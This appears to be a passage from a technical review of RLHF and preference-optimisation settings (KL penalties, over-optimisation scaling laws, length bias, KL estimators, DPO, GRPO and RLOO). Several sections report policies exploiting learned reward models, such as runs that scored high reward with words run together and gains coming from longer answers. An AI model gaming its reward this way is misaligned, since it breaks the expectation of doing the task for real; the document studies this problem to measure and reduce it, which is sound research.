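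J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the optimum is π*. π* is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. Under the optimal policy, the odds are exp(1/β) to 1 in favour of the response with the higher reward. That is about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and about 485 million to 1 when β is 0.05, the value in several of the PPO setups above.

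Only the ratio r/β appears in the optimum, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. A published beta therefore means little without the scale of the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 at all three model sizes, but the standard deviation of their reward models' validation scores was 1.36 at 2.8 billion parameters and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. The 6.9-billion model would have needed a beta of about 0.07 to give the penalty the same relative weight as in the 2.8-billion model. This conversion is rough because the standard deviations include differences between prompts. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the optimum, since a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in Z.

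A PPO run with a beta of 0.05 will normally end long before the policy reaches such an extreme optimum, so how far the policy gets depends partly on the length of the run.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding the point where more training starts to hurt requires measuring the real quality of answers at many stages of many runs, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as Coste and colleagues later did. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and then trained policies against the proxies.

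The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The slope of this curve is a − b ln d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold score at that peak is b times d.

If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. Lowering b to 0.35 moves the peak to a divergence of about 41. Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size of reward model, but b changed smoothly with size. Small differences between reward models can therefore move the best stopping point a long way, and a KL target copied from another project may be badly wrong.

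The fitted curve also shows roughly how much a badly chosen training length matters. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

| Training length, relative to the best | Share of the peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Half | 85% |
| The best length | 100% |
| Twice | 61% |
| 2.7 times | 0% |

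By this arithmetic, stopping at half the best length loses much less than training for twice the best length. The percentages are approximate, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training for four epochs on the same ones didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

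#### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, which they had set to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have.

This result fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty kept long runs stable, since a policy that stops drifting doesn't go past the peak. It also means that a penalty can't make up for a poor reward model. But Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and saw signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so it is weak evidence that the penalty never improves the trade-off.

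The final checkpoint of a single run shows performance at only one point in training. If a new method stops near its peak and the PPO baseline has gone past its own, the comparison reflects where each run stopped as much as how good the methods are. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence doesn't reliably fix this, because methods differ greatly in how much KL divergence they need for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more than best-of-n sampling. It is safer to save several checkpoints of each run and choose among them with a judge that wasn't used in training.

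#### More comparisons and a larger KL budget

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain is proportional to the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow with that logarithm, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about 6 nats.

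The measured peaks in gold score followed this slow growth. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57.1%. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of 8,192 sampled responses by exp(r/β), without reinforcement learning. PPO uses much more KL, so the numerical values of their budgets don't carry over to it.

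### Two failed runs

Two of the four 1-billion-parameter policies that Huang and colleagues trained ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Their reward after the KL penalty, which is what training maximises, was higher than in the other runs, even though they had learned to write summaries with the words run together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

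At a beta of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 2.5 points of reward for a divergence of 50 and 4.25 for a divergence of 85. On the validation comparisons, the 1-billion-parameter reward models gave scores that averaged 2.1 and went up to about 8.3. A policy that produced text scoring near the top of that range could still gain reward overall after the penalty. Reward models of this size also agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, so bad text with a high score was probably easy to find.

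These two runs had the highest reward of the four, but the KL curve or a few samples would have shown the problem. Reporting only the best seed would have hidden it, and averaging all four would have made PPO look weak at this size.

### Response length

Most over-optimised text is less obvious than that. The most common way for a policy to gain reward without improving is to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length in three settings: WebGPT (questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, grouped the responses by length into 20-token bins, and compared the policy with the SFT model within each bin.

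| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is imprecise because few SFT and PPO answers had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain remained when comparing answers of similar length. Stack answers started close to the length limit, so they had less room to get longer.

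For the last row, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded answers for being close to a target length. The results were within two points of those from the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may prefer long answers, but such a preference can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than those from length-only PPO. Removing the KL penalty from length-only PPO also cut its win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text.

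The reward models relied on length far more than the preference data justified. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the labels only 56% to 63% of the time, but among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward-model score was 0.55 to 0.72.

#### Ways to control length

Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies. Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. A dash marks a combination with no usable result.

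| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaling rewards by their running mean and standard deviation | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Leaving long answers out of the updates | 127, 48% | — | — |
| Subtracting a length penalty from the reward | — | — | 72, 44% |
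| Balancing the comparisons by length | — | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Adding answers to other prompts as rejected examples | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

No remedy worked in all three settings. Tripling the KL coefficient nearly halved answer length on WebGPT but made the answers less preferred in every setting, so the penalty limited how much the policy changed without making its answers better. Rescaling the rewards had a similar effect on WebGPT, which would be expected if it shrank the scores, because shrinking the rewards is equivalent to raising the KL coefficient. The best results came on Stack, where balancing the reward model's training comparisons gave shorter and better answers. The same balancing on WebGPT produced a reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time.

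Some of PPO's gains are not explained by length. Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length and found that PPO beat SFT at every length. They capped responses at 53 tokens, which left little room for padding. They also found that normalising the rewards produced shorter summaries with a lower win rate, but the gap in win rate disappeared among summaries of equal length, so it came from length rather than quality.

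Removing the length bias does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

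### Estimating the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the responses the policy has written. Write u for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's. The three usual estimates for a token are

K1 = −ln u, K2 = ½ (ln u)², K3 = u − 1 − ln u.

K1 is the log-ratio from the earlier sections. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 while the policy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The true KL divergence is 0.105. K1 is 0.69 when the policy draws the first token and −0.29 when it draws the second. The corresponding values of K3 are 0.19 and 0.05. K1 and K3 both average 0.105 over many draws, but K3 varies less and is never negative. K2 averages 0.121, slightly too high.

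*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes an estimator that has the same average as K1 but is less noisy. In tests on controlling the sentiment of generated text, this estimator made training more stable and more often gave the best available trade-off between reward and KL.

#### In the reward or in the loss

PPO subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant without a value model, instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, which is not equivalent. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence generally doesn't give the divergence's gradient, and that several open-source projects and papers make this mistake.

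The two-token example shows how large the error can be. The middle columns of the table below give the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the first token's probability, which the reference model puts at 0.2. Training lowers the probability when this gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

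| Estimate and position | Policy at 0.4 | Policy at 0.1 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.98 | −0.81 | |
| K1 in the reward | 0.98 | −0.81 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | 0.98 | −0.81 | Not tested |
| K3 in the loss | 0.83 | −1.11 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.15 | 0.30 | Collapsed |

K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but doesn't, on average, pull the policy towards the reference model, because the reference model's term is a constant and disappears on differentiation. K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. It is positive for any token on which the two models disagree, so it penalises a token that the policy already uses less often than the reference model does, making it rarer still. In the runs by Shah and colleagues, K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every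 beta from 0.05 to 1.

Using K3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, gives the gradient of a different quantity, the divergence of the reference model from the policy. This still pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which probably explains why training was stable. But putting K1 in the reward gave better models. At a beta of 0.05, the relative gains over K3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

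K3 gives an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is biased. The common description of K3 as unbiased, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) applies to a GRPO loss, is therefore only partly right. K2 has an unbiased gradient but a biased value, so *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes using K3 to report the divergence and K2 to compute the gradient. It also shows that K2's gradient becomes biased once the policy has been updated after generating the batch. PPO has the same problem whenever it reuses a batch.

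The standard PPO baseline, with K1 in the reward, is the soundest of the configurations Shah and colleagues tested. Two papers that report a KL coefficient of 0.05 may have applied penalties of different strengths, or one may have applied no penalty on average.

#### Adaptive beta

Some programs adjust beta during training. The researcher sets a target KL divergence, and the program raises beta when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. A target in nats doesn't depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, which removes one source of confusion when researchers compare reward models. Researchers still have to choose the target, and the curves from Gao and colleagues imply that the best value varies with the reward model. Researchers who use adaptive beta in a baseline need to report the target and the divergence actually reached, because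 readers can't learn much from the starting beta alone.

### Training without a penalty

Whether a run needs a KL penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from. Yuan and colleagues dropped it when training on checked answers, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward. But a checker can still accept wrong answers, such as faulty code that passes incomplete tests, and the policy can lose abilities that the checker doesn't measure. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the KL penalty as still common in training on checked answers.

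Shah and colleagues worked only with checked answers, and in their main experiments a smaller beta gave better results. This was true on science questions as well as mathematics, so the penalty didn't seem to be preserving other abilities there. But runs without a penalty were unstable when responses came from policies 5 to 20 updates old, as happens in large systems that generate and train at the same time. A beta of only 0.005, with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, kept these runs stable. Here the penalty compensated for stale data rather than for a faulty reward. They note that regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

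The experiments by Gao and colleagues show that PPO with a learned reward model can work without a KL penalty if training stops in time. The researchers knew when to stop because they had a gold score. People who train on human preferences don't have one, and their reward model can't replace it. Without the penalty, their results therefore depend on how often they check the policy's answers with an independent judge.

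## Alternatives to PPO and their settings

PPO is demanding to run and tune, so researchers have looked for simpler algorithms. DPO removes reinforcement learning. GRPO and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline keep it but drop the value model. With all three, badly chosen settings can still ruin a training run.

### How DPO follows from the optimal policy

The previous section showed that the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty is π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. PPO moves towards this policy by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed DPO in 2023, instead solved the formula for the reward:

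r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

This is no use on its own, because computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the scores of the chosen response, y_w, and the rejected one, y_l. Both responses answer the same prompt and so have the same Z, which cancels:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β × [ln(π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))].

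The last step puts this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))]),

where σ is the logistic function. The policy now trains like a reward model whose score for a response is β times the response's log-ratio.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training raises the chosen response's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected one's to −1, then with a β of 0.1 the score difference is 0.3, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, so DPO can make both responses less likely as long as the rejected one's log-ratio falls further.

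A small β lets the policy move much further from the reference model, as in PPO. In the example, predicting the human choice with a probability of 0.9 requires a gap of 22 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1, and 220 when β is 0.01.

DPO needs no reward model, no value model and no sampling during training, so it has no clip range, λ, sampling temperature or number of passes over each batch to set. The remaining choices are β, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the number of epochs, the reference model and the comparisons. The comparisons matter more than in PPO because the policy never receives a score for its own answers. The derivation guarantees the same optimum as RLHF only if the data cover all the responses that matter, which a fixed set of pairs can't do.

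### How much DPO's settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of DPO's learning rate and β on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. They first ran SFT on Olmo 3's instruction data, at a learning rate of 0.00003, and then ran DPO for one epoch on 258,622 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, about 2,031 updates. They trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate (0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.000004) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). For the Qwen models, they also tried extra combinations, chosen separately for each size. Training and evaluation took about 11,849 H100 GPU-hours.

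The models were scored on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, on which a language model judges the answers. The other seven, called static in the paper, have fixed answers or rules and test areas such as school mathematics, science and instruction following.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of settings were about 295 Elo points apart. A 400-point Elo difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so the best model would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model. If the 176 points refer to the best combination, the worst one would lose to the SFT model about two times in three. The 16 combinations in this comparison spanned only an eightfold range in each setting, narrower than the range of PPO learning rates in the published setups above.

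#### Validation loss is a poor guide

Choosing a setting by validation loss, the usual low-compute method, fails here. Mahadik and colleagues selected the run with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs and calculated its regret, which is 0 if the selected run is the best at that model size and 1 if it is the worst. Averaged over the five Qwen sizes, the regret was 0.50 on static benchmarks and 0.62 on chat benchmarks, compared with about 0.5 for a random choice if scores were spread evenly. On the smallest model, the selected run was the worst for chat.

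DPO loss was a poor guide to benchmark scores, partly because β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and overall benchmark score ranged from −0.67 at the smallest size to 0.67 at the largest. Validation loss was a reasonable guide for SFT within one recipe. The difference makes sense because SFT loss measures how well the model predicts good answers, while DPO loss measures only how well it separates two given answers.

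The share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly was no more reliable in general. At fixed β, it ordered the runs almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes but hardly at all at the three larger ones.

#### Chat and static benchmarks prefer different settings

Benchmarks measure quality more directly, but the best settings depend on which benchmark is used. The table gives the best learning rate and β that Mahadik and colleagues found for each group of benchmarks.

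| Qwen3 size | Best for chat | Best for static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.000008, β 0.01 | 0.000004, β 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 0.000004, β 0.02 | 0.000008, β 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.0000004, β 0.01 | 0.000002, β 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.0000004, β 0.01 | 0.000004, β 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.0000004, β 0.01 | 0.000004, β 0.02 |

At the two largest sizes, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat benchmarks. A paper that tunes DPO on static benchmarks and then reports a chat win rate may therefore be using a badly tuned baseline without making an obvious mistake.

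Seven of the ten settings use the lowest β that the team tried, so the best β may be lower still.

The four chat benchmarks mostly ranked the settings similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. Rankings from the static benchmarks were barely correlated (−0.10 to 0.27), partly because those benchmarks test different abilities. Similar rankings don't prove that the chat benchmarks measure quality correctly, since judges can share a bias. But two judge models from different developers ranked the nine shared combinations almost identically on every Qwen model except the smallest, where their rankings had a correlation of −0.27. Very small models are therefore risky stand-ins for larger ones when tuning settings.

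#### Reusing settings on another model or dataset

Researchers often copy DPO settings from a related model, but the ranking of settings can change with model size and family. On chat benchmarks, the nine combinations of settings ranked similarly for the two smallest Qwen models and similarly for the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. When Qwen models were paired with Llama models of similar size, the rankings on all eleven benchmarks agreed for the smallest pair (correlation 0.67) and conflicted for the other two (−0.67 and −0.40).

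On all the benchmarks combined, the best of the nine combinations for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a regret of 0.997. Yet the two models' best combinations had the same β, and the smaller model's learning rate was only twice as high. The sharp fall may be partly due to chance, because Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination with one seed. They measured how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much they would vary between repeated runs.

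Changing the preference data had an even larger effect. The team repeated the nine runs at each Qwen size on UltraFeedback, a popular set of AI-labelled comparisons. At the smallest size, the same combination was best on both datasets. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. The highest learning rate in the grid worked best on UltraFeedback at every size. One reason may be shorter training, since UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs gave only about 469 updates in one epoch, less than a quarter as many as the Olmo data. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effects of the data's content and the number of updates, but a researcher who switches datasets usually changes both.

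This result also complicates comparisons between datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained models on five open DPO datasets with the same training settings to make the comparison fair. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 after SFT to 54.0 with the Tülu pairs, but only to 50.4 with HelpSteer and 50.2 with a set of coding pairs. Some of that gap surely reflects the data, since the coding pairs improved programming scores and lowered several others. But if each dataset has its own best learning rate and β, using the same settings for all of them favours the datasets those settings suit.

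The labels were also noisy. In four of the five datasets, an independent reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues used such scores to filter the five datasets into a mixture that was 30% smaller than the Tülu pairs and did better on key benchmarks.

#### Tuning with partial runs

Tuning on the target model takes less compute than might be expected, because early checkpoints already reveal much of the final ranking. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of combinations after 600 updates, about 30% of a run, with the final ranking. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.90 for the four smaller Qwen models and 0.63 for the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the combination that led after 600 updates also finished first.

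Training nine combinations to 30% and finishing only the best two takes about as much compute as four full runs, instead of nine. A full DPO run of the 14-billion-parameter model took about 165 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, finishing all nine would cost roughly $3,000 before evaluation, and finishing only the best two would cost about $1,350.

Early rankings call for caution because they can still change. For one model on UltraFeedback, the correlation with the final chat ranking was only 0.08 after about 20% of training, then recovered to 0.72 at 30%. The checkpoints also came from full-length runs, whose learning rate was still high at that point. A run planned to end at 30% would lower its learning rate sooner and might give a different ranking.

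Mahadik and colleagues also tested search algorithms that choose new settings based on earlier results. They simulated the searches by interpolating between the logged runs. With time for about 16 full runs, the most consistent algorithm beat random search under all four interpolation methods, but by only 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations of the benchmark scores. No algorithm was detectably better than random search when there was time for only about two full runs.

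### Variants meant to need less tuning

This sensitivity has led to many variants of DPO, several of which are presented as easier to tune. When choosing a baseline, it matters whether they actually have fewer settings to get right.

β-DPO, from 2024, adjusts β to the data during training. Its developers found that the best β depends on how far apart the chosen and rejected responses are. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reprint their win rates. When the two responses were close, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5. When they were far apart, it rose from 7% to 31%. An automatic β is therefore a reasonable idea, but the researcher still has to choose the value around which it varies.

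SimPO, also from 2024, removes the reference model. It scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token, which stops long responses from getting lower scores merely because they have more tokens. It also asks the chosen response to lead by a margin, γ:

loss = −ln σ(β × d − γ),

where d is the difference between the two average log-probabilities. Suppose the averages are −0.6 for the chosen response and −0.9 for the rejected one, so d is 0.3. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the expression in brackets is −0.4, and the pair still has a strong effect on training. With a β of 8 it is 1.4, and the pair has much less.

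SimPO saves memory and time but is harder to tune, because its two settings, β and γ, interact. Fan and colleagues list search ranges with three values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. In their own test on pairs of similar responses, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%.

ξ-DPO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, divides d by the sum of the two averages, ignoring the minus signs. In the example, 0.3 divided by 1.5 gives 0.2, whatever β would have been, so β drops out. The loss then pushes this ratio towards a target, ξ. To set the target, the researcher computes the ratio for every pair under the starting model and takes a high percentile. They recommend the 95th for datasets labelled by a strong reward model, where the responses tend to be close, and the 99.9th for datasets labelled by a weaker one.

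Small changes in the percentile made little difference, but using the percentile recommended for the other kind of dataset greatly reduced the win rate. On a Llama dataset of the first kind, the 95th percentile gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%, while the 99.9th gave 19.2%, below the starting model's 24.0%. The method removes the search over β and γ but still requires classifying the dataset correctly, and the ratios themselves hardly help with that. The 95th percentile was 0.35 for this dataset and 0.33 for a Llama dataset of the second kind, yet the recommended targets were 0.35 and 0.90.

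*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another variant, RMiPO, which computes γ separately for each pair. It gives a smaller margin to pairs in which the prompt makes the chosen response much more likely than it makes the rejected one. The researcher sets a minimum and maximum for γ instead of a single value, and still sets β. Liao and colleagues adapt only γ because, they argue, β merely rescales the gradient. The SimPO example contradicts this, since changing β also changed how much the pair counted.

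Their measurements on plain DPO are more useful. When they varied β for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the training curves and validation results looked similar, but scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench differed sharply. A β of 0.01 worked fairly well, while every other value they tried did much worse, sometimes worse than the SFT model. This agrees with Mahadik and colleagues that a low β works better and that validation results are not useful.

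| Variant | What it removes or automates | What the researcher still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | A fixed β | A starting β |
| SimPO | The reference model | β and γ |
| RMiPO | The reference model and a fixed γ | β and the limits of γ |
| ξ-DPO | The reference model, β and γ | The percentile for ξ |
| SimPER | The reference model, β and γ | No setting in the loss |

SimPER, in the last row, is the only method here whose loss has no hyperparameters. When Fan and colleagues trained a Mistral model with it, the length-corrected win rate was 24.3%, compared with 33.2% for their own method. They used the same learning rate for both, which may not have been the best one for SimPER.

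All of these variants still require a learning rate. Fan and colleagues used a different rate for each of three model families, taking the rates from earlier work. Mahadik and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by a factor of two had large effects, so a method with one fewer setting in its loss can still need a full sweep.

### Comparing several responses to one prompt

DPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it doesn't sample from the policy during training, so the policy can't learn from its own responses. REINFORCE, an algorithm from the 1990s, keeps the sampling and is simpler than PPO. It treats the whole response as one action and changes the response's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, which here means an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. PPO gets this estimate from the value model, but REINFORCE can get it by sampling several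 responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards.

In the leave-one-out version (RLOO), the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For the first response, the others average 1/3, so its advantage (reward minus baseline) is 2/3. For the second, the others average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the two correct responses and pushes down the probability of every token in the two wrong ones. Leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, so subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average.

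GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, both are 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The division is a more important difference from RLOO than the change in the average, which alone would give ±0.5, three-quarters of the RLOO values.

| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
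|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67, 0.67 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.013, −0.013, −0.013, 0.013 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the third row, a learned reward model gives the responses almost the same reward, but GRPO treats them as if two were right and two were wrong. If the small differences are noise, the policy learns from noise. Dividing by the standard deviation also has a benefit, because doubling every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. A KL coefficient in the loss therefore keeps its relative weight when the scale of the rewards changes, which isn't true of PPO.

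The last row shows that the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it get the same reward. The number of responses per prompt, called the group size, is therefore an important setting. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the answers in a group of 4 will be all correct or all incorrect in 66% of cases. For a group of 16 the figure is 19%, and for a group of 64 it is about 0.1%. Larger groups take proportionally more compute to generate.

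GRPO otherwise works like PPO, with the same clipped ratio for each token and a KL penalty in the loss. It has no value model and gives every token of a response the same advantage, so it doesn't need λ, but the clip range, β and the learning rate still have to be set. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) argues that GRPO can be more sensitive than PPO to several of its settings because it has no value model to stabilize training. This is plausible, but establishing it would require a comparison in which both methods are tuned.

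### Which settings matter in GRPO-style training

The main studies of these settings trained models on mathematics problems with checked answers. Their results may not apply to learned reward models, which give continuous scores that the model being trained can exploit.

#### Ceilings and speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the largest of them. They started from a version of GRPO without a KL penalty and changed one design choice at a time on a model with 8 billion parameters. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve for the share of held-out problems solved after C GPU-hours:

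R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve shows how a short comparison can lead to the wrong choice of method. Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 and both have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and gets halfway there from its starting score after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.34. After 16,000, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.56. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which the method that looked better on a small compute budget did worse on a large one.

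Papers on new algorithms usually don't emphasise the choices that raised the ceiling most. For example, computing the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between generation and training software described earlier, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A researcher who compared two algorithms in programs with different precision could mistake this nine-point gain for the effect of a better algorithm.

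The type of loss also mattered. DAPO, a popular modification of GRPO, uses PPO's clipping with a wider upper limit. GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole response, and CISPO, which limits the ratio but keeps learning from every token, reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. Three ways of normalising the advantages, including one that omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, performed about the same. Training reached a similar ceiling much sooner when responses were generated continuously instead of in separate batches.

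Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is good evidence that the curve works for a stable recipe, but the ceilings estimated from shorter runs are less certain because they are extrapolations.

#### Tricks that depend on the starting model

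Earlier papers had made opposite recommendations, such as whether or not to divide by the standard deviation, and had tested them on different models and data. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the techniques into one program and tested them one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both pretrained and post-trained versions, with easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 problems each. Every prompt had eight responses, and the learning rate was 0.000001 throughout.

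Most techniques helped only in some conditions.

| Technique | Where it helped |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the division by the standard deviation | Easy data, where most responses to a prompt get the same reward |
| Subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation | More robust overall |
| Raising the upper clip limit | Models that had already been through post-training |
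| Averaging the loss over all tokens equally | Pretrained models, with little benefit for the others |
| Ignoring responses that hit the length limit | Short and medium reasoning tasks |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves. If seven of eight responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the size of the update, compared with doubling it for an evenly split group.

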